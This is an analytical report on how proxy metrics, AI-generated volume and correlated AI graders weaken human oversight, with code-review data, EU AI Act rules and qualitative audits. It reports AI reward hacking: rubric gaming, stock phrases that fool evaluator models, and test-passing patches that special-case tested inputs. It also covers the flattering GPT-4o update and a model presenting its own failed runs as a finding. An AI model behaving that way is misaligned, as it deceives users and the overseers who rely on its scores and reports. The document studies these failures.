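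Reviewers also have to learn to review well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found tentative evidence that people and AI worked better together in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Officials who approve thirty-year policies get no such feedback. If their only feedback is a proxy, they will learn to approve whatever raises it.

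### What happened when code output doubled

Code review at software companies offers a rare chance to observe a human approval point under pressure. Developers submit proposed changes to a product as a pull request, which colleagues usually review before the changes are accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to help double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

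The company reached that point in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold over early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
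| Share a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Silent approvals are not always careless, since some changes are trivial. Still, as the time for each case shrinks, this is roughly the pattern we would expect if human review were becoming a weaker check.

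Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept pace by letting more changes bypass human reviewers.

Yet the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is what one would expect if they were simply busier. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, because a company that had begun shipping badly broken code would probably have had to undo more of it.

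A stable revert rate is much weaker evidence of whether the remaining review was any good. AI reviewers might have caught what people used to catch, or the people might never have caught much. Faults may also have gone unnoticed, because fewer people were reading the code and someone has to find a fault before the change can be reverted. He and colleagues add that the rate misses defects that nobody reverts, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. If the rate stays level while the volume of changes triples, the number of reverted changes triples too.

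The revert rate also doesn't measure what reviewers learn. Developers come to know their own product partly by reading colleagues' code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and did not work significantly faster on average. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Such losses of understanding would not appear in a company's figures until people had to repair something the AI could not, which is the stage of Christiano's story that matters most.

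This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and unusual enthusiasm for them. But as often happens with targets, its count of accepted pull requests showed the speed-up but not the change in who was reading the code.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds that organizations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,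 authority and support.

The law covers two of the conditions for a checkpoint, understanding and the power to refuse, though Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. It sets no minimum time for a case and gives no explicit protection to an official who refuses often. Requiring awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy, given how the AI-trained physicians performed. An agency could meet the letter of both articles by giving a trained reviewer a working override button, even if that reviewer had to handle four hundred files a day.

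The Act's coverage is also uneven. Its high-risk list includes systems that judge eligibility for essential public benefits but not ordinary automated trading or budget drafting, although a budget does far more to set a city's direction than a single benefits decision.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits, from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was to give companies access to technical standards before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

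Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that case democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. To gather the evidence, an agency could insert known errors into a trial run and count how many its staff catch. This would be a small burden compared with learning that the oversight fails after several years of wrong decisions.

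### The arithmetic of a growing queue

Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and spends 12 minutes on each case, so that she can clear 40. If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to decision:

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases she can clear in a day and λ is the number that arrive. The wait becomes serious well before she reaches her limit:

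| Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 20 | 24 minutes |
| 36 | 2 hours |
| 39 | 1 working day |
| 40 or more | Keeps growing |

A reviewer who can check 40 cases a day is comfortable when an AI system produces 20, but has no slack when it produces 40. If output doubles again to 80, the backlog grows by 40 cases a day. After 20 working days, 800 cases are waiting, and she would need another 20 days to clear them even if no more arrived. A second reviewer would only match the inflow, leaving no time for a hard case or a sick day, so the office needs at least three reviewers. Its wage bill rises with output, while a rival that removed its reviewers would avoid both the extra wages and the delay.

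If the office keeps just one reviewer for those 80 cases, it has to choose how to spend her eight hours:

| What she checks | Time per case | Cases nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 6 minutes | 0 |
| A random half | 12 minutes | 40 |
| The ten with the highest stakes | 48 minutes | 70 |

Requiring human approval for every decision is the policy most likely to lead reviewers to approve without really checking, even though it looks the safest. It may still be right where each mistake is serious and reviewers can spot it at a glance.

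A random sample lets half of the individual errors through, but it is good at exposing recurring faults. If the same fault affects 5% of cases, a sample of 40 has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of including at least one. If the reviewer recognizes a faulty case only a fifth of the time, about as often as the inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion, her chance of catching the fault on a given day falls to 33%. Over five days, it rises to 87%. Repeated sampling can therefore make up for mediocre reviewers as long as their misses are random. It doesn't help if nobody in the office can recognize the fault, for instance because they all judge cases by the same misleading target.

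Checking only high-stakes cases focuses attention on the decisions that could do the most damage, but somebody has to rank them. If every payment above £10,000 needs approval, a system that scores better by avoiding delay may learn to split a £12,000 payment into two of £6,000. Drift toward proxies may also consist largely of small decisions that no sensible ranking would put near the top. Combining high-stakes checks with random ones seems better than relying on either alone. A reviewer with 80 cases and eight hours could give 36 minutes to each of the eight most serious cases and 12 minutes to each of 16 others chosen at random, as long as the office accepts that nobody will read the remaining 56.

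Sampling can also test whether the people giving approval understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors at AI companies pick out important pieces of research and ask the staff responsible to explain them without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. If the staff could not, development of that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose permission to release anything. The interviews would take little of the company's time, but a failed one could delay a product, and managers would be under pressure to find auditors who ask easier questions.

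## Using several metrics and changing them

People who set an institution's targets can use several metrics, so that a trick that raises one is likely to lower another. They can also change a metric before anyone has learned to exploit it. Both defences take much less work than having people read every case, and neither needs an AI system to explain itself. But using several metrics protects only what at least one of them measures, and changing a metric helps only if someone can tell what the old one missed.

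### What happens to whatever nobody measures

Imagine a town that cares about health, learning, safety and friendship, and has a budget of 12 to divide among them. Each contributes the square root of what the town spends on it, so the first unit of spending does more good than the second:

value = √*a* + √*b* + √*c* + √*d*, where *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 12

An optimizer that can measure all four spends 3 on each, for a value of 4 × √3 = 6.93. If the town has no measure of friendship, an optimizer spends 4 on each of the other three and nothing on friendship, because moving money from friendship to any of them always raises the score.

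| Attributes measured | Spending on each | Spending on each of the rest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | – | 6.93 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 3.46 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under fairly general conditions, if optimizing a proxy settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. The proof assumes that people value more of every attribute, that each attribute has a lowest possible level, and that resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The proxy must reward more of everything it includes and omit at least one attribute. The functions describing value, the proxy and the resource limit must also be continuous, with no sudden jumps. If an omitted attribute were above its lowest level, the optimizer could lower it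 slightly, use the freed resources to increase something measured and score better, so it would not have finished.

Optimizing for only some attributes can still raise the true value at first. Suppose the town starts out spending only 1 on each attribute and leaving 8 idle, for a value of 4. An optimizer that measures only health and learning might first spend the idle money on those two, which raises the value to 6.47. It would then move the last unit from both safety and friendship to health and learning. This raises the measured score by 0.43 but lowers the true value by 1.57, to 4.90. Anyone who judged the two metrics by the first stage alone would conclude that they worked.

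Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the damage has no limit under two conditions. First, whatever minimum standard is set, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or below that standard. They express this by requiring certain sets of states to be compact, and steadily diminishing returns are a typical reason it holds. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the town, nothing can fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

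The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it can hold even when optimizing a proxy leaves people better off. In his example, value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Starting from 2 of each, maximizing *x* alone gives about 4.25 of *x* and no *y*, slightly more than the original total of 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, though proxies can fail even with such a limit.

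Under Neth's replacement condition, some omitted attribute must be above its minimum today, and every achievable state that puts it at its minimum must be worse than today. Incomplete metrics are therefore most dangerous where things are already going fairly well. In the town example, the best achievable value with any attribute at zero is 6.00. A town already above 6.00 will end up worse off if it fully optimizes an incomplete set of metrics, but a town at 4.00 would gain even from optimizing just two metrics.

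These results describe where optimization ends but not how fast it gets there, and few human institutions have ever pursued a target to its limit. AI training comes closer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to answer medical and science questions, with rubrics that combined many metrics as the reward. Even when a strong AI grader applied the rubrics during training, frontier models judging without them preferred the original model, while judges using them preferred the trained one. The answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The evidence that the rubrics caused this decline is correlational, but the decline is what one would expect from the theorem.

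### Graders that make the same mistakes

Metrics that cover the right attributes can still fail together. Reported burglaries, complaints and emergency calls all fall if residents stop contacting the police, so three improving figures may amount to little more than one piece of evidence. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent measures a set of *n* is worth:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

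Here ρ is the average correlation between the measures' errors. If ρ is 0.5, ten measures are equivalent to 1.8 measures with unrelated errors, and adding more with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.

AI developers have had this problem with reward models, which predict human ratings. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined reward models in groups of five. The groups were harder to exploit than single models, especially when their members had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But assistants trained against the groups still overused formulaic answers, and summarization models still wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for general quality. All five members made the same mistakes in these cases, so averaging their scores did not correct them.

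Choosing graders from different companies helps only to a limited extent, because their models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

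Newer models make fewer mistakes but share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two answers on a general test and a safety test:

| Panel | Worth in independent judges (general test) | Majority right, general test | Majority right, safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
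| Five small open models | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On the general test, GPT, Claude and Grok all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Adding weaker models with different blind spots made the panel's errors more independent. This improved accuracy on the safety test, where the frontier models had little advantage, but on the general test the three frontier models did better alone. Adding more independent graders therefore helps only if they are also reasonably good. Overlooking shared errors can mislead buyers as well as trainers. In up to 28% of comparisons on one set of test questions, treating ten judges' votes as independent made one set of answers look significantly better than another when a more careful statistical test found no significant difference.

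A grader from another model family can still detect errors that a model's own uncertainty misses. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how surprising one model's answer was to a second model. On a broad knowledge test, this measure scored a wrong answer higher than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) used the same kind of signal as a training reward. A small model trained this way beat its untrained version in 70% of comparisons when the grader came from another family, and in 63% when it graded itself. The outside grader was also much larger, so its family may not explain the whole difference. A model could also learn to imitate the grader's style, because the reward measures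 how unsurprising an answer is rather than whether it is right.

Optimization makes the errors that graders share worse. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each grader's error into a part that all graders share and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the individual part but not the shared part, and a system that tries many answers will tend to find the ones that every grader overrates. They also prove that the graders' scores cannot reveal a shared error. If every grader overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better. Agreement among graders is therefore only weak reassurance, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

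Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics, with the model and three others from different families judging whether its answers were correct. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had found stock phrases that persuaded most of the evaluators to accept wrong answers. Giving the evaluator the right answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. These known answers helped more than the extra evaluators did, but most social aims have no answer key.

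### Changing the metric as needs change

With two fixed metrics, the town ended at 4.90. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it could do much better with two metrics at a time if it kept changing them. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value it yields per unit of resources, which in the town is highest for whatever has the least money. At each stage, the town would optimize only its most and least sensitive attributes and hold everything else fixed:

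| Metrics in use | Health | Learning | Safety | Friendship | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6.45 |
| Health and safety | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 6.74 |
| Learning and friendship | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.90 |
| Health and learning | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.92 |
| Safety and friendship | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6.93 |

Changing the metric four times gives the same result as measuring everything at once. But somebody has to be able to measure friendship when the metric includes it, know how much another unit of it is worth, and stop the optimizer from changing attributes that the current metric leaves out. Neth objects that people who could do all this would hardly need proxies. The optimizer must also work slowly enough for people to keep up, and must not obstruct the change of metric.

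He suggests a less demanding policy, in which people optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then build a better one. They would need to know only whether life was improving, not by how much. This seems practical for a city whose new traffic target is causing obvious trouble. It is less practical where harm takes ten years to appear, or where a recession or flood makes things worse at the same time and nobody can tell which decline the metric caused.

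### Announced and secret metrics

Employers have struggled with incomplete measures for much longer than AI developers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a flawed reward to an employment contract, which never covers everything the employer wants. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that when two tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer can measure only one, a bigger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. If the unmeasured task matters enough, a flat salary can be better than any bonus, because many people do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus. The nearest equivalent in AI training is to optimize less, for example by stopping early.

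Rotating the metric seems to protect both tasks while keeping the bonus. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week for arithmetic, writing and art. The school tests either arithmetic or writing, never art, and the teacher earns a bonus equal to the square root of the hours spent on the tested subject.

| What the teacher knows in advance | Arithmetic | Writing | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school will test arithmetic | 10 | 0 | 0 |
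| The school will test writing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| It will test one or the other, with equal chances | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Arithmetic has an 80% chance and writing 20% | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the school alternates the tested subject and announces each choice in advance, the teacher neglects whichever subject won't be tested. This may be tolerable for work that can wait, such as repainting bridges, but not for work that has to happen every week. If the school keeps the choice secret, the teacher splits the time between the subjects because the bonus has diminishing returns. Five hours on each subject guarantees a bonus of √5 = 2.24, while ten hours on one gives an even chance of 3.16 or nothing, an average of 1.58. If the bonus rose in proportion to hours, every split would earn the same on average, and a teacher indifferent to risk would have no reason to balance the subjects. A surprise test has little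 effect if it is rare. With a 20% chance of a writing test, the teacher spends only 6% of the time on writing unless the school raises the bonus for it. In this example, the bonus would have to be four times as large to restore the even split.

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied a richer version in 2018, in which workers know better than their employer which task is easier for them. If the pay formula is published, they can favour the easy task. If they do not know how much each task will count, cautious workers protect themselves by balancing their effort between the tasks. They also bear more risk, so the employer has to compensate them. Secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done, when the workers only slightly prefer one to the other, and when they dislike risk enough to hedge. It does not help with a task that workers know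 will never count, such as the teacher's art class.

Why secrecy should work on an AI system is less clear, because reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward, and scoring a random half of a rubric gives much the same average reward as scoring all of it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still found, in *Rubric Dropout*, that leaving out criteria at random helps. They trained models on medical and science questions, ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. A stronger grader that was not used in training scored the models' answers to other questions. For the largest model trained on science, the average score late in training was 50.4 with the full rubric and 57.4 with half the criteria missing. The corresponding medical scores were 28.2 and 30.1.

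Yang and colleagues suggest that varying the criteria makes training noisier for answers that depend heavily on one criterion, so tricks that exploit that criterion are reinforced less consistently. They present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Random criteria slowed the reward hacking but didn't end it. In the science run, the stronger grader's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric.

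Their method also shows why rotating among overlapping metrics works poorly. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting and each has a 50% chance of being absent, all three are absent only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together worked better. A government that rotated among reported burglaries, complaints and emergency calls would have the same problem, because its score on every measure would improve if residents stopped reporting problems.

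### Exams, AI benchmarks and GDP

School tests offer some of the best evidence that changing a metric can expose a false improvement. In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on an American school district that had replaced its standardized test. Third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, then returned to the old level within four years. Pupils who then took the old test for the researchers scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had. Schools had apparently learned to prepare children for whichever test counted, so much of the gain on each test did not carry over to the other.

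A low-stakes test can expose such inflation without replacing the official one. The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests samples of American pupils, gives each pupil only some of the questions, and has no direct consequences for pupils or their teachers. In the 1990s, Kentucky's fourth-graders gained more than three times as much in mathematics on the state's high-stakes test as on this assessment. Pupils may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count, but that would explain the gap only if their effort had also been falling. The low-stakes test remains informative because nobody gains much by preparing for it. If Kentucky had paid schools for their results on it, schools would have had a reason to prepare for it too.

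High stakes can also hurt people who play fair. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes scandals in several American states where teachers and principals altered pupils' scores. An honest teacher who took over a class whose scores had been altered could appear to have made the pupils do worse, and could lose their job for it.

AI developers update benchmarks for similar reasons. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on a popular set of problems with their scores on new, similar problems. Some models did up to about eight percentage points worse on the new ones, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones, while the strongest models showed little difference. LiveBench, another benchmark, regularly replaces its questions. New questions guard against memorization,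 but they don't fix what a benchmark leaves out. A new arithmetic test, for example, measures a model's honesty no better than the old one did. Neth also defends changing what benchmarks test, which critics often call moving the goalposts. If a system passes a test of intelligence without being generally intelligent, people learn that passing the test doesn't require general intelligence.

Governments have mostly tried to supplement GDP, not replace it. Since 1990, the United Nations has published the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Until 2010 it was a simple average of the three, so a gain in one could fully offset a loss in another. Adding measures together is risky under heavy optimization. If the town's index added up its spending on all four attributes and gave health slightly more weight, an optimizer would put the whole budget into health.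 The value would fall to 3.46, even though the town measured everything it cared about.

The UN switched to a geometric mean, which multiplies the components together and penalizes imbalance. The economist Martin Ravallion pointed out that this greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries. A poor country's index could rise even as its health system collapsed, if its economy grew slightly. One way to avoid disputes over how to combine the figures is to publish them separately, as Thomas recommends, alongside first-hand accounts from the people affected. But a government with one budget still has to decide how much health to give up for how much schooling, and publishing the figures separately leaves that decision to whoever reads them.

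More recently, in the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN member states requested an expert group to recommend a small number of universally applicable measures to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as its chairs. Few officials' budgets or careers depend on such indicators, so they may stay fairly reliable, as low-stakes tests do, but this also limits their influence. If they begin to influence governments more, governments will have more reason to manipulate them.

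### What these defences cost

Changing a metric makes it harder to compare one year with another. When the school district's scores fell under its new test, parents could not tell how much the children had learned without knowing how they would have done on the old one. Running both measures for a few years solves this, but it doubles the work and gives people more time to learn how to game the new one. A regulator that changed its measure of bank safety every year might catch more tricks but be unable to tell whether banks were getting safer.

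Designing good metrics takes expert time. Checking them can also be expensive. Yang and colleagues' stronger grader cost 20 times as much as the one they trained with, so they used it only every 20 steps. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles of reward models often cost more to train or run. Random criteria are an exception because they needed no extra grading. In the science run, the largest model scored 95.7 on the full training rubric with them and 94.8 without them, so a developer could adopt this defence with almost no competitive disadvantage.

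Adding metrics also leads to more arguments over weights, but getting the weights somewhat wrong does less harm than leaving something out. If the town's optimizer counted health twice as heavily as it should, the value would fall from 6.93 to 6.55. Leaving out friendship would reduce it to 6.00. A town that cannot agree on how much friendship matters would still do better to include it at a rough weight than to wait for agreement, as long as it has a usable measure of friendship.

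Secret rules are unfair to the people judged by them. A teacher who could lose a job under hidden criteria cannot prepare for them or challenge a mistake, and a dishonest manager could choose the criteria afterwards to suit a favourite. An institution can keep much of the benefit of secrecy by publishing everything it might measure and the odds of each measure being drawn, and hiding only the result of the draw. The teacher in the example knew the odds and still split the hours evenly. An independent body could make the draw in advance and publish the result after the period ends.

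Competition makes it harder to use several metrics and change them outside AI training. Investors, parents and voters like a single number they can compare across companies, schools or countries. A company that spreads its effort over ten measures will tend to do worse on the one investors watch than a rival that focuses on it. The company could do better in the long run but might lose funding before then.

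### Who picks the next metric

Changing a metric depends on somebody noticing that the current one has failed. An institution's staff know most about its weaknesses, but they also have reason to choose a measure they already do well on. An outside regulator has less to gain from the choice but usually knows less. Handing the choice to an AI system raises the problem Christiano foresaw, because it would need its own proxy for a good metric, such as fewer complaints about the metric.

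Afrin and Shihab's proof applies to people as well as to AI graders. If a government's indicators all miss the same thing, no analysis of those indicators will find it. Adding more indicators of the same kind won't help either. In mathematics, known answers to 1% of the problems were enough to keep training aimed at correct answers. The closest substitute for known answers in a school, a hospital or a police force is for somebody to examine a small sample of cases closely, without a preset score, and ask whether the people involved are better off.

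## Qualitative audits

In a qualitative audit, the auditor reads cases in full and judges them without reducing them to a preset score. A hospital inspector might follow forty patients' files from arrival to discharge, talk to the nurses who treated them, and report whatever seems wrong.

A qualitative audit differs from an additional metric because the auditor decides what to look at. Suppose a government judges hospitals by how many patients wait over four hours in the emergency department, counting from when they come through the door. The government could add a second number, such as deaths within thirty days. An auditor reading the files might notice that many patients first spent an hour outside in an ambulance, and she can report this even though nobody had asked about ambulances.

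An auditor can examine whatever a fixed score leads people to neglect, and the organization being audited can't easily prepare because it doesn't know which files she will pick or what she will object to. But she has to be independent enough to deliver bad news, see the original cases, know enough to recognize a fault, and have the power to make somebody act. The harm must also leave some trace in the cases she reads. If a city lets its parks decay because no target covers them, an auditor who reads only housing files won't find out.

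### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

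Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers elsewhere in the company were studying related problems. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

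OpenAI therefore launched the model because its metrics were good, despite the testers' vague unease. By Sunday 27 April the company knew the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and said its testers had noticed something its metrics missed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

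The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery is a good way to make people like them. The results understandably prevailed because they seemed to show what users wanted. A larger test would not have fixed the problem, because it would only have measured the same thing more precisely.

The testers also look more reliable in hindsight than anyone could have known at the time. OpenAI does not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers sense a problem in 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 harmful ones and 18 harmless ones, so an objection would be right only 31% of the time. That may not justify cancelling an update, but it does justify waiting a week while somebody reads several hundred conversations. The testers had access and expertise,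 but they could not make the company wait.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not say how strong an objection must be to stop a launch.

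OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process. The tests are sensible, but they turn the testers' discovery into another metric, which will help detect the same fault next time but not one that nobody has identified yet. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is a better proxy, but a person can remain satisfied for years with an assistant that always agrees with them.

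### Work that scores well and reads badly

Software offers many direct comparisons between scores and judgement, because programs can test code automatically and experts can read it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from real software projects. An AI system writes a patch (a set of code changes), which succeeds if it passes the project's tests.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three of these projects whether they would accept the patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score,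 according to daily.dev's summary. Some of the rejected patches were poorly written or broke other parts of the program, and many failed to fix the problem.

These patches came from AI agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after criticism. In *Research Update* (2025), METR had found a similar gap on 18 tasks, where agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without improving its tests, formatting or general quality. The larger study also provided weaker evidence that the maintainers' approval of the patches was rising more slowly than the benchmark scores. If so, anyone following the benchmark would increasingly overestimate progress.

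In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Shreshth Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem, then ran each one alongside the official fix. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the official fix. One patch applied the required encryption settings only to the file names that appeared in the test.

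Arunkumar and colleagues quote a higher figure, 28.5%, from Rajan's work. This is close to the 28.6% that Rajan now says he would get without comparing patches with the official fix. On three of the 14 tasks behind the 28.6%, the only passing "exploits" turned out to be the real solution. Even 22.4% may overstate the problem, because two correct programs can differ in unimportant ways. Only four tasks (8.2%) showed a difference in a case that the problem description mentioned.

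The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a differing patch on 57.8% of the same tasks. On 21.8% of the tasks, it found a patch that differed on a described case. The tests had not changed, so a score that is safe to use with one model may be unsafe to use with its successor.

Tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least six times each. Rajan reports that the tests for at least 59.4% of those tasks rejected correct solutions. People reading the cases could notice both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions, which the overall score hid.

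Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models' benchmark scores with judgements of how well they did its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A buyer who looked only at the index could tell which models were ahead, but not that even their work fell short of that standard.

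Epoch's grading is partly a qualitative audit and partly a metric, because people read the work in full but mark it against a rubric. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, which used older models, the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a colleague had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who understood the experiment could see that this conclusion was worthless, however well the rest of the report met the criteria.

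Epoch used only 11 tasks in that round, and other employers would have different standards. The comparison is better evidence that scores and judgement can differ than of how much they differ in general.

### Crimes that the police did not record

England and Wales have used an independent survey to audit police records nationally. Since the early 1980s, interviewers for what is now the Crime Survey have asked a large sample of households about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. Officers gain nothing by influencing the answers. The survey ran every few years at first and has run continuously since 2001.

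The survey found that crime fell by 17% between 2006/07 and 2011/12, while police records of comparable offences fell by 33%. Regular outside audits of the records had stopped around the start of that period. In January 2013 the Office for National Statistics suggested that forces had been following the recording rules less closely. Late that year James Patrick, a serving London officer, told a parliamentary committee that the police were manipulating their figures. In January 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew the official mark of quality from the figures.

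The police inspectorate then examined about 10,000 reports from the public across all 43 forces, comparing what people had told the police with what the police had recorded. Its 2014 report estimated that forces failed to record 19% of reported crimes, more than 800,000 a year. The estimated share was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed about 3,200 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found about a fifth of them wrong, including more than 200 involving rape.

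The inspectors largely blamed poor training and supervision, but about two-fifths of the staff who made recording decisions and answered a survey said that performance targets or other pressures were distorting those decisions.

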